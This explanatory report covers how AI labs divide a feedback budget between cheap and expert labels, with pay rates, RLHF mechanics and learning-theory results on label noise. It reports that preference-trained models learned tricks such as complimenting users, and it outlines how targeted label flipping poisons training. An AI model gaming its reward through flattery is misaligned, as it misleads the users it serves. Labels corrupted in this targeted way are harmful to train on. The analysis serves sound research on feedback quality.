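# Many Cheap Labels or a Few Expert Ones: Dividing a Fixed Feedback Budget in AI Alignment

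## What kinds of feedback can a lab buy, and what do they cost?

Developers build a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude in two broad stages. First the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Then developers adjust it so that it answers questions usefully, follows instructions and declines to help with harmful requests. In this second stage, people, and increasingly other AI models, give feedback by judging what the model produces, and developers use those judgments to train the model further and to test the result.

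The quality of feedback varies widely. With a fixed budget, a lab (a company that builds AI models) can hire many people with no special training to make quick judgments, or a few lawyers, doctors or engineers to make slow ones. The choice matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because a model learns the mistakes in its feedback too. Many poor judgments can teach it things that are false, but a small set of excellent ones may leave most subjects uncovered.

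### The kinds of feedback

A label is one recorded judgment about an item, which in alignment work is usually a model's response. The most familiar kind is the preference comparison, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better. Comparisons are quick when the rater knows the subject, because the rater does not have to write anything or even know what an ideal answer would look like.

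A correctness judgment records only whether an answer, or one step in a calculation, is right. It suits mathematics, code and factual questions. In programming, a computer can often make the judgment for free by running the code against tests.

Labs also pay people to write demonstrations, which are the answers a model should have given. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for *You Could Be Next* (The Verge and New York Magazine, March 2026; in Chinese as 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026). Some of them wrote demonstrations, which the industry calls "golden outputs". Others also explained every step that led to the answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud, so that a model could imitate the reasoning too.

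The product in most demand lately is the rubric, a list of scoring criteria for one task. *Feeding the machine*, The Verge's December 2025 investigation of the training-data industry, describes one from a medical benchmark that OpenAI released. The prompt concerns an unresponsive neighbor, and a response earns credit for advice to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. The benchmark contains nearly 50,000 criteria. Once experts have written a rubric, a cheaper rater or an AI model can use it to label any number of responses.

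Rubrics became popular because preference comparisons had given disappointing results. According to *Feeding the machine*, models trained on comparisons tended to pick up easy tricks, such as complimenting the user, and even when experts made the comparisons, the models often learned to sound more expert without becoming reliable enough to use. Labs still buy the older kinds of feedback, and Edwin Chen, founder of the data company Surge AI, told The Verge that demand for all of them keeps growing.

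### How labels train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the method that gave ChatGPT its conversational manner, and it works in two steps. The lab first collects preference comparisons and uses them to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. Most reward models rest on a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

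P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded comparisons as closely as possible.

In the second step, the language model writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model from changing too much from its starting version. People don't read most of these responses, which makes RLHF affordable because a limited number of human judgments can steer training on a far larger number of responses. But mistakes in the labels can also affect many responses that no rater saw. If raters tend to prefer longer answers regardless of their content, the reward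 model will score longer answers higher, and the language model will become long-winded even on subjects the raters never looked at.

### Cheap labels, expert labels and two kinds of error

A cheap label comes from a rater without special knowledge of the subject. The rater may be a crowd worker, who does short tasks through an online platform, or an AI model, whose labels cost almost nothing. An expert label comes from a person trained in the subject. Expert labels cost more and are more reliable, but experts also make mistakes and disagree. The training must be in the subject being labeled, so a radiologist's comparison of two summaries of a tax ruling counts as a cheap label, even if the lab pays a radiologist's rate for it.

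The error rate of a set of labels, written η (eta), is the probability that a given label is wrong. At η = 0.3, about 30 labels in 100 are wrong. For a choice between two options, labels with η = 0.5 are no better than coin tosses.

Two sets of labels with the same error rate can differ greatly in value, depending on where the errors fall. Random errors are independent and equally likely on every item. Volunteers sorting ballots by hand occasionally put one in the wrong pile, but they do not all misplace the same one, so a few recounts by different volunteers will settle the result. Systematic errors are those that raters share on particular kinds of item. For example, many passers-by asked for the capital of Australia will say Sydney instead of Canberra, and asking a thousand more people will not help, because many of them will be wrong for the same reason.

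Most feedback contains both random and systematic error. A tired crowd worker who clicks the wrong button adds random error. Crowd workers who all prefer a confident legal answer that cites a non-existent case add systematic error, which a lab won't detect if it looks only at how well they agree with one another.

### What an hour of judgment costs

The highest advertised rates are now well above what most professionals earn in an hour. In October 2026, Bloomberg found recruiters offering up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). An earlier Bloomberg report, summarized in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, put Surge AI's top rate at $1,000 an hour, for startup chief executives and venture capital partners.

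These are the maximum rates for particular openings. Mercor, one of the largest companies that recruit experts for labs, paid an average of $110 an hour in October, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes also cautions that such listings do not establish how common specialist assignments are. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a guide from a recruiting company, gives $15 an hour for entry-level annotators. Surge AI's general platform has paid around $30 an hour.

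*The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, offers the broadest view of the market. It computes the median advertised hourly rate for each platform and field. On December 4, 2026, it covered 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate.

| Field | High platform median | Low platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
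| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Pay within a single field varies about as much as one would expect it to vary between crowd workers and professionals. This is partly because some platforms hire mainly in countries with lower wages. But even among roles open to US residents, the top platform typically pays 4.35 times as much as the bottom platform for the same kind of work, and the ratio reaches 12.5 in the category that combines law, medicine and finance. Qualifications probably account for much of the remaining difference, since a "law" role may require a practicing litigator or only someone who once took a law course. What a lab pays for "legal experts", and how often they make mistakes, therefore depends on which qualifications it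 requires.

Nobody outside the labs knows exactly what they spend in total. Investors and industry insiders told The Verge it was roughly over $10 billion in 2025, most of it from about five companies. Lu, citing Time, gives roughly $1 billion a year for each major lab. The two estimates do not fit together well, since the first implies closer to $2 billion per company. It is clearer that spending is growing. According to documents behind The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, report that Handshake's revenue from AI training has reached nearly $1 billion a year.

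Labs also pay more than the contractor's wage. According to a New York Times article republished in Malaysia's The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor paid its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in August 2026. That is about $1.5 billion a year. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates the company's annualized gross revenue at $2 billion in June and $3 billion at the end of October. On these figures, clients paid very roughly $1.40 to $2 for every dollar contractors received.

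### From an hourly rate to a price per label

Hourly rates understate the difference between cheap and expert labels, because experts usually get the harder items and spend longer on each. The price that matters for a budget is the price per label:

price per label = hourly rate × minutes per label / 60 + recruitment + checking + delay

Suppose a crowd worker at $15 an hour takes three minutes to decide which of two chatbot answers is better. That label costs 75 cents in wages. Now suppose the answers concern a point of employment law, and a lawyer takes thirty minutes to look up the statute and check the citations. At $141 an hour, the high platform median for law, the review costs $70.50. The lawyer's hourly rate is about 9 times the crowd worker's, but the lawyer's label costs 94 times as much. (The minutes are assumptions for illustration; real tasks vary a lot.)

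| Lawyer's hourly rate | Cost of a 30-minute review | Crowd labels for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| $20 (low platform median) | $10.00 | 13 |
| $141 (high platform median) | $70.50 | 94 |
| $400 (top advertised rate) | $200.00 | 267 |

Rubrics cost more. People who work on them told The Verge that it is not unusual to spend ten hours or more on one. At Mercor's average rate of $110 an hour, ten hours comes to $1,100 in wages. Labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run, and 10,000 would cost about $11 million. Such an order makes sense only if each rubric is used to score many responses.

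The other terms in the formula can be large. Checking is the easiest to estimate. If a second lawyer repeats one review in five, the average price rises from $70.50 to $84.60. Recruitment is a cost per person, so its cost per label depends on how many labels each person completes. If it costs $300 to find and vet a lawyer who then finishes 30 reviews, recruitment adds $10 to each. An intermediary's percentage fee raises both prices but leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

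Projects often end before recruitment has paid off. Katya, a former journalist in Dzieza's report, had her first Mercor project stop after two days and learned several days later that it was over. Another worker in the report was trying to write requests that would defeat a model, and the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. The worker switched off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Copilot for help, which data companies strictly forbid. Shorter time limits lower the nominal price per task, but in a case like this the client pays an expert's rate for work that an AI model has partly done.

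### The budget

With a price for each kind of label, the lab's problem fits on one line:

B = c_w n_w + c_e n_e

B is the budget, n_w and n_e are the numbers of cheap and expert labels, and c_w and c_e are their prices. With B = $100,000 and the wage costs from the example, c_w = $0.75 and c_e = $70.50. The lab can buy about 133,000 crowd judgments, 1,418 legal reviews, or any mixture with the same total cost. If it spends $10,000 on lawyers and the rest on the crowd, it gets 141 reviews and 120,000 crowd judgments. Each additional review means 94 fewer crowd judgments.

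The equation shows which mixtures of labels the lab can afford, but not which one trains the best model. That depends on the error rates and on how much of the error is systematic. The equation also applies only if the lab can buy any number of expert labels at a constant price, which it often can't. Experts are limited in number and tend to do this work alongside other jobs. Mercor's daily payments in August averaged about $133 per contractor, which is little more than an hour of work a day at the October average rate.

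A deadline adds a second limit. If a lab can find ten suitable lawyers who will each work ten hours a week, and each review takes half an hour, they can complete at most 10 × 10 × 4 / 0.5 = 800 reviews in four weeks. Those cost $56,400. The remaining $43,600 cannot buy more legal reviews at this price before the deadline, so the lab has to spend it on cheap labels, offer higher rates to attract more lawyers, or wait.

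Some kinds of feedback also become harder to produce as models improve. In 2025, a linguistics expert who wrote tasks that OpenAI's models could not solve told The Information of having been able to write three or four a week for o3, but only one or two for its successor, GPT-5.

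## How many unreliable labels are worth one reliable label?

Learning theorists largely settled this question for random error in the late 1980s. If every label has the same chance η of being wrong, independently of the others, each is worth about (1 − 2η)² of a correct label. At η = 0.3 that is 0.16, so seven such labels are worth slightly more than one correct label.

### Why the best model still comes out ahead

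In learning theory, a hypothesis is one rule that a model could end up following. Suppose a hypothesis answers a fraction R of yes-or-no questions wrongly. The lab can't observe R, because it has only noisy labels, but it can count how often the hypothesis disagrees with those labels. A disagreement arises if the label is right and the hypothesis wrong, which has probability (1 − η)R, or if the label is wrong and the hypothesis right, which has probability η(1 − R). Adding the two gives

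disagreement rate = (1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R

As long as η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, so a hypothesis with a lower true error also has a lower disagreement rate. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, traces this result to a 1988 paper by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird. Random errors therefore don't change how hypotheses rank. A perfect hypothesis still has the fewest disagreements, even though it appears to fail on a fraction η of the items.

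Label noise makes hypotheses look closer in accuracy than they are. If two hypotheses have true error rates of 5% and 15%, and the labels are wrong 30% of the time, the hypotheses will disagree with the labels 32% and 36% of the time. The gap between them shrinks from ten percentage points to four.

### What noise costs in labels

The error in a measured disagreement rate shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of labels, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. Noise multiplies the gap between two hypotheses' disagreement rates by 1 − 2η. To tell them apart as reliably as before, the error must shrink by the same factor, which takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels. In the example, the gap shrinks to 0.4 of its original size, so it takes 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many labels.

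Angluin and Laird turned this reasoning into a guarantee. A learner that picks the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements will have a true error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of labels satisfies

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H| / δ) / (ε² (1 − 2η_b)²)

Here |H| is the number of hypotheses under consideration, one of which must be perfect, and η_b is an upper limit, known to the lab in advance, on the label error rate. The proof derives the number of labels needed to measure every hypothesis's disagreement rate to within ε(1 − 2η)/2, which is half the gap between the disagreement rates of a perfect hypothesis and one with error ε. At that precision, no hypothesis with error ε or more can look better than the perfect one.

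With a million hypotheses and ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives about 14,000/(1 − 2η_b)² labels, which is 87,500 if η_b is 0.3 and 350,000 if it is 0.4. A lab that plans for a 40% error rate when the crowd is wrong only 30% of the time will therefore buy four times as many labels as the guarantee requires.

| Error rate η | Exchange rate (1 − 2η)² | Labels needed per correct label |
|---|---|---|
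| 5% | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 6.25 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.01 | 100 |

A neural network can represent far more than a million hypotheses, so the absolute figures don't carry over to a real project. The noise factor, 1/(1 − 2η)², is more robust. As Diochnos explains, a measure of complexity called the VC dimension can replace ln|H| when the number of hypotheses is infinite, and later bounds improve 1/ε² to 1/ε. The noise factor remains in both cases.

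Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) apply the same discount to language models in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, where D labels with error rate η count as D(1 − 2η)² clean ones. Their experiments tested a broader version of the idea by training translation and language models on text deliberately corrupted to seven levels of quality. The effective amount of data fell more slowly than the quality did. Corrupted text is different from flipped labels, but the result suggests that the classical discount could overstate the loss from some kinds of noise.

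A lab that doesn't know its raters' error rate, η, can estimate it without expert labels if the errors are random. A perfect hypothesis disagrees with the labels at the rate η, so the lowest disagreement rate in a large sample is an estimate of η. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries upper limits on η of 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, each time with a larger sample, until one is safely above the lowest disagreement rate. The estimate comes out too low if raters share a mistake that a hypothesis can learn, because that hypothesis agrees with the raters when they are wrong.

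### The break-even price

A dollar spent on cheap labels buys (1 − 2η_w)²/c_w correct-label equivalents, where η_w is the cheap raters' error rate and c_w is the price of a label. A dollar spent on experts buys (1 − 2η_e)²/c_e. The two are equal when

c_e / c_w = ((1 − 2η_e) / (1 − 2η_w))²

If experts cost more than this multiple of the cheap price, the cheap labels are the better buy.

| Crowd error rate | Break-even multiple, experts wrong 5% of the time | Break-even multiple, experts wrong 15% of the time |
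|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.25 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| 40% | 20 | 12 |
| 45% | 81 | 49 |

Most of these multiples are small compared with actual differences in price. In the earlier example, a lawyer's review cost 94 times as much as a crowd judgment. $100,000 buys 1,418 lawyer reviews, which are worth 1,149 correct labels if the lawyers are wrong 5% of the time. The same money buys 133,333 crowd judgments, which are worth 1,333 correct labels even if the crowd is wrong 45% of the time, but only 853 if it is wrong 46% of the time. When the crowd's error rate is this close to 50%, misestimating it by one percentage point can reverse the decision.

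The formula also implies that a lab should never mix the two kinds of label. Each label adds a fixed amount of value for a fixed price, so the whole budget should go to whichever kind adds more value per dollar.

Training a legal assistant on 133,333 near-random guesses would be unwise, because the calculation holds only for random error, and much of a crowd's error on legal questions is likely to be systematic. Learning can tolerate random error in 45% of labels, but far less adversarial error. A theorem by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, which Diochnos also proves, shows that if an adversary can replace both items and labels, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε once the adversary controls a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the examples. For a target error of 5%, that fraction is about 4.8%.

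### Counting information instead

The formula (1 − 2η)² applies to questions with two possible answers. Information theory provides a more general measure, which is the mutual information between the label and the correct answer, divided by the entropy of the correct answer. The entropy is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone labels the item, and the mutual information is the amount of that uncertainty the label removes. The ratio is the fraction of a correct label that a noisy one is worth.

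For a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely, the share is

1 − H(η), where H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η)

By this measure, one correct label is worth 3.6 labels at η = 0.2, 8.4 at η = 0.3 and 34 at η = 0.4. These figures are somewhat higher than the classical ones, but they rise with η in nearly the same way. For experts with 5% error, the break-even multiple is 6 rather than 5 against a crowd with 30% error, and 99 rather than 81 against a crowd with 45% error.

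Guan, Gulshan and colleagues tested the measure in *Who Said What* (2017) on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Before training a small neural network, they replaced some of the correct labels with randomly chosen wrong digits. Each image then kept the same label throughout training, so the network could not average out the noise by seeing an image several times with different labels. When 80% of the labels were wrong, each label carried 0.044 units of information about the true digit, compared with 2.3 for a correct label. By this measure, 60,000 of these labels should be worth 60,000 × 0.044 / 2.3, or about 1,150 correct ones. In practice, about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results.

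The network was also much more accurate than its labels. With correct labels, it misclassified 1.01% of test digits. With half of the labels wrong, it misclassified 2.29%, and with 80% wrong, 8.23%. Learning remains possible at 80% because the wrong labels are spread across nine other digits, so the correct digit still appears on 20% of labels and each wrong digit on only about 9%. The experiment used a small network, an easy task and artificial noise, so it confirms the theory where its assumptions hold exactly but doesn't show whether human raters make mistakes of this kind.

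### More items or more votes per item?

So far, each item has had one label. A lab could instead collect several labels on each item and keep the majority's answer. If 2N + 1 raters judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

q = Σ C(2N+1, i) p^(2N+1−i) (1 − p)^i, summed from i = 0 to N

where i is the number of raters who are wrong. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, used this formula to ask when repeated labels are worth their cost. For raters who are wrong 30% of the time, three votes give the right answer 78% of the time and five votes 84%.

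Taking a majority vote on each item reduces errors but uses labels inefficiently. Suppose a lab can afford 300 votes, each with a 30% chance of being wrong. Spread over 300 items, they are worth 300 × 0.16 = 48 correct labels. Three votes on each of 100 items leave an error rate of 21.6%, so they are worth 100 × 0.32 = 32 correct labels. Five votes on each of 60 items are worth only 27. Extra votes on an item mostly confirm the first one, while a vote on a new item always adds information. Dorner and Hardt proved a related result for labels used to test models rather than train them.

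The comparison changes when the items themselves cost money. The table assumes that each vote costs $1 and that raters are wrong 30% of the time.

| Votes per item | Majority is right | Cost per correct-label equivalent, items free | Cost per correct-label equivalent, items $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | $6.25 | $37.50 |
| 3 | 78% | $9.30 | $24.80 |
| 5 | 84% | $11.01 | $22.02 |
| 7 | 87% | $12.51 | $21.45 |
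| 9 | 90% | $13.98 | $21.75 |

When items are free, collecting one vote on each is the cheapest way to learn. When each item costs $5, a single vote wastes most of that money, and seven votes are best, though anything from five to nine costs nearly the same. In alignment work, a prompt with two chatbot responses costs almost nothing to produce, so one vote makes sense. A task that an expert spent ten hours writing may cost more than $1,000, so a few extra checks add relatively little to the cost.

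Sheng and colleagues found the same pattern on 12 datasets when they added random errors to known labels and trained decision trees on the results. When raters were right only 60% of the time and an item cost three times as much as a label, five votes per item worked better than one label on 11 datasets and equally well on the other.

They also found cases where repeated labels worked better even though items were free. On data about mushrooms, with raters who were right 60% of the time, adding votes to 100 existing items improved the model more than labeling new ones did. With raters who were right 80% of the time and 50 existing items, labeling new items was better. The result at 60% conflicts with the simple calculation because that calculation assumes the learner extracts all the information in its labels, and a decision tree that fits individual wrong labels does not. The researchers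 themselves explain that new items help most while the model's accuracy is still rising steeply with more data, and cleaner labels help more once it has leveled off.

A lab can give some items more votes than others, but sending the extra votes to items on which raters disagree worked badly in these experiments. With raters who are right 60% of the time, an item with 600 votes for "yes" and 400 for "no" is almost certainly a "yes", but it still looked contested, so the method kept adding votes to it. The method also never returned to items where the first few raters happened to agree on a wrong answer. A better rule estimates the probability that the current majority is wrong, which depends on the number of votes as well as the split, and combines it with the model's uncertainty about the item. At 60% rater accuracy, average model accuracy was 79.5% with this rule, compared with 73.7% when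 the extra votes were spread evenly.

Recording how the votes split also helps. If three raters who are each right 70% of the time label every item, they will agree unanimously on about 37% of items, and those labels will be right 93% of the time. The majority label on the remaining items, where the vote is two to one, will be right only 70% of the time. A learner that gives the unanimous items more weight gets the equivalent of 0.37 correct labels per item, compared with 0.32 if it weights all majority labels equally. That is still less than the 0.48 it would get from the same three votes spread over three different items, assuming extra items are free.

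### Finding out which raters are good

Raters differ in skill, but a simple majority vote counts them equally. Suppose three raters make independent errors and are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time. Their majority vote is right 78.8% of the time, slightly less often than the best rater alone. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule weights each vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rater's accuracy. This gives weights of 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39. The first two add up to less than the third, so the two weaker raters should never overrule the strongest one.

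The lab needs to know each rater's skill to do this, and it usually doesn't. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a solution in 1979. Their model assigns each rater a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix, that records how often the rater gives each possible answer for a given correct answer. The method starts from the majority vote, uses it to estimate each rater's matrix, re-estimates the correct answers from the matrices, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle. Raters who often agree with the other reliable raters gain weight.

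This requires several labels on each item, which is a poor use of money when items are free. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) describes a method that needs only one label per item. It trains a model on the labels from all the raters, then compares each rater's labels with the model's predictions. A careful rater will agree with the model more often than one who clicks at random, so the method gives more weight to labels from raters who agree more often and trains the model again. Two rounds were enough for a substantial improvement.

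The researchers proved that one label per item is the best use of a fixed labeling budget when raters are right at least 82.5% of the time. This threshold depends on their guarantee, in which the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)⁴, where η is the error rate. That is faster growth than in the classical bound. In experiments, single labels won at much lower accuracies. In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, a fifth of the simulated raters were competent and the rest guessed, so about 28% of labels were right. Single labels still gave the lowest error with the new method. With the standard Dawid–Skene approach, accuracy improved as the number of votes per item rose from one to five, because that approach can't estimate raters' reliability when no two of them label the same item.

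The same researchers also used the original crowd labels from MS-COCO, a set of photographs in which workers had marked the objects present. With a budget of 35,000 annotations, it was again best to label as many photographs as possible, once each. When they used all nine annotations per photograph, their method scored 0.451 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while majority voting scored 0.433 and a model trained on the dataset's final, checked labels scored 0.512. Nine independent votes should remove most random error, so the remaining gap suggests that the workers made some of the same mistakes.

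Weighting labelers also helps when they are experts. Guan and colleagues also studied 126,522 eye scans that ophthalmologists had graded for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. Two doctors gave the same scan the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded the same scan twice gave it the same grade 70.7% of the time. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion was wrong on 23.8% of test scans, as judged by a panel of three retina specialists. Training the network to predict each doctor's opinion separately reduced the error to 21.9%, and learning how much weight to give each doctor reduced it to 20.6%. A method in the Dawid–Skene tradition, which estimated the correct labels first and then trained on them, barely helped (23.7%).

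Another option is to find the good raters early and give them the rest of the work. Heinecke and Reyzin (2019), in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, propose doing it in stages:

- Many workers vote on a small set of items, enough that the majority is almost certainly right on each one.
- The lab uses those items as an exam and picks the workers who score best.
- The selected workers label the remaining items once each.

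If workers are wrong 40% of the time on average, the formula the researchers use requires 265 votes per exam question to bring the chance of a wrong majority down to 1%. The votes must all come from different people, because the model assumes that a worker always gives the same answer to the same question. But the exam's size does not depend on how much labeling comes afterwards. If the best workers are wrong only 10% of the time, about 1.6 of their labels in the main task are worth one correct label, compared with 25 labels from workers chosen at random. The approach therefore suits large projects where a few skilled workers have to be found in a large crowd. It works less well if those workers can do only a few hours a week.

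### What changes for preference comparisons

Raters comparing two responses make more errors when the responses are closer in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater picks the worse response with probability 1/(1 + e^r) when the better one scores r points higher.

| Lead of the better response | Raters pick the worse one | Comparisons needed per correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 45% | 101 |
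| 0.5 points | 38% | 17 |
| 1 point | 27% | 4.7 |
| 2 points | 12% | 1.7 |
| 3 points | 5% | 1.2 |

A single average error rate hides this variation. It also overstates the harm, because most mistakes occur on close pairs, where choosing the worse response does little harm. These mistakes are also useful, because if raters always picked the better response, their votes would show only which response is better. Since raters make more mistakes on close pairs, the share of votes each response receives also shows how much better one is than the other.

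Careless errors are different. Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, but 30% of their recorded choices are then reversed regardless of the pair, perhaps because they click the wrong button. Standard training can't distinguish careless errors from close calls, so it underestimates the gap between the responses. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that if a fraction q of the noisy labels favors one response, training will learn a lead of ln(q / (1 − q)). With 30% of choices reversed, a true lead of 1 point becomes 0.37, a lead of 2 becomes 0.63 and a lead of 4 becomes 0.81, and the learned lead can't exceed 0.85 however large the true lead is.

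The responses keep their order, as in the classical result, but the gaps between their rewards change, and the gap between a mediocre response and a terrible one nearly disappears. Because training weighs the reward against a penalty for changing the language model, the smaller gap does less to steer the model away from the terrible response.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, offer a correction. They work with direct preference optimization, or DPO, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Let L be the training loss for a comparison as recorded, L′ the loss if the two responses trade places, and ε the probability of a reversal. Their corrected loss is

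((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random reversals, this equals the loss on clean labels. If L₀ is the clean loss and L₀′ is the loss with the labels reversed, the expected numerator is (1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L₀ − εL₀′] + ε[(1 − ε)L₀′ − εL₀]. The L₀′ terms cancel, leaving (1 − 2ε)L₀.

The correction removes the bias caused by noisy labels, but training on them still takes more comparisons. For a simplified class of models, the researchers prove that the gap between the trained model and the best possible one is at most proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), where n is the number of comparisons and d the number of parameters. Keeping this limit constant therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as noiseless labels would, which is the classical exchange rate. In their experiments on movie-review sentiment and on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless responses, ordinary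 DPO deteriorated at high noise rates, and the corrected version deteriorated less. The method needs a value for ε, which a lab has to estimate or choose by trial on held-out data.

How well separated the good and bad responses are also affects the number of comparisons. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyze a model whose internal representations of the two kinds of example form two clusters. They prove that its error stays near zero as long as the noise rate is below one half by a margin of order

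((2 + γ) / γ) × √(log N / N)

where N is the number of comparisons and γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. Apart from the logarithm, this again means that N grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Looser clusters raise the requirement further. Reducing γ from 2 to 0.5 multiplies the number of comparisons by about six. A crowd that is good enough for obvious differences between responses may therefore need far more labels to teach subtle ones, even at the same error rate.

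When weighing label noise, we also have to consider how slowly reward improves with more comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Each small model then chose the best of up to 8,192 responses, and the large model scored the choices. The best achievable score grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added a little less than the one before.

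The researchers repeated the test with Bradley–Terry noise, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. The scores followed the same kind of curve, with a slightly looser fit, and they suspect the noise takes more comparisons to average out. At a uniform error rate of 33.6%, the classical formula would make 300,000 noisy comparisons worth about 32,000 clean ones. On a √(log M) curve, cutting the data to a ninth in this way loses only about a third of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. By the same arithmetic, a lab that buys nine times as many cheap labels should expect a modest gain.

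Under the theory behind the curve, the gain in reward is also at most proportional to the square root of either log M or K, whichever is smaller, where K measures how far training may move the language model from its starting point. If a lab keeps K small to prevent the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model, then beyond some point more comparisons can't raise this limit, no matter who makes them.

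## When do more cheap labels stop helping?

More cheap labels stop helping when raters are wrong more often than right on some kinds of item. On those items, more labels add support for the wrong answer. A lab can't see this in an average error rate, because the average may be well below one half even if most raters get every question of a certain type wrong.

### Right more often than not, on every kind of item

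The exchange rate (1 − 2η)² assumes that raters are equally likely to be wrong on every item. In practice, some items are harder than others. Learning theorists allow for this with a weaker condition called Massart noise, after the statistician Pascal Massart. If η(x) is the error rate on item x, the condition is

η(x) ≤ η_b < 1/2 for every item x

Enough labels will recover the truth if raters are right more often than not on every kind of item, because most labels for each kind will then be correct. The error rate can still vary between items, for example from 5% on easy ones to 45% on hard ones. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that under this kind of noise, any learning method that approaches the best possible performance on the noisy labels also approaches it on the true ones.

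For questions with more than two possible answers, *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) finds that the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones if and only if, on each item, the class most likely to be correct is also the most frequent label. That class doesn't need more than half of the labels, as the experiment on handwritten digits showed.

The hardest items determine how many labels a guarantee requires. *Risk bounds for statistical learning* shows that error falls roughly as d/(nh), where n is the number of labels, d measures the complexity of the hypotheses, and h = 1 − 2η_b, with η_b the raters' error rate on the worst items. This error is measured against the noisy labels, where a mistake on a hard item may add only h to the disagreement rate, so the true error can be as large as d/(nh²). This is the classical discount again, with the error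 rate on the worst kind of item in place of the average. If that rate is 45%, the guarantee requires 100 times as many labels as error-free labeling would, even if most items are easy.

### Raters who want to do harm

Malicious raters are not necessarily worse than careless ones. In a model called malicious classification noise, an adversary controls each label with probability η and can flip it or leave it alone, taking all previous labels into account. Diochnos presents a theorem by Robert Sloan that learning under this noise takes no more labels than the classical guarantee requires for random flipping at the same rate.

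The proof starts from an adversary who flips every label it can, which is the same as random noise. It then restores the labels the real adversary left alone. Each restored label removes one disagreement between the perfect hypothesis and the labels. A bad hypothesis also loses a disagreement if it is right about that item and gains one if it is wrong, so the perfect hypothesis's lead stays the same or grows by two.

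The theorem assumes that there are finitely many hypotheses, that one of them is perfect, that the learner finds the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest labels, and that the lab knows an upper limit on η below one half. It also assumes that the labels the adversary can change are chosen at random, with the same probability for every item. The adversary therefore can't raise the expected error rate on any kind of item above η, so correct labels stay in the majority.

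An adversary who can choose which labels to flip does far more damage. In Diochnos's example, the adversary picks kinds of item that together make up slightly more than a fraction ε of the data, then flips just over half of the labels on each kind. The learner gets all of those items wrong. If ε is 10%, flipping slightly more than 5% of all labels is enough to cause an error of 10%. Raters can do the same damage unintentionally, because if most of them share a misconception about one type of question, their errors will be concentrated in the same way.

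### Two crowds with the same average error

Suppose two crowds each get 25% of labels wrong. The first crowd's errors are spread evenly over all items, so its exchange rate is (1 − 2 × 0.25)² = 0.25, and four of its labels are worth one correct label. A model trained on enough of these labels can become perfect.

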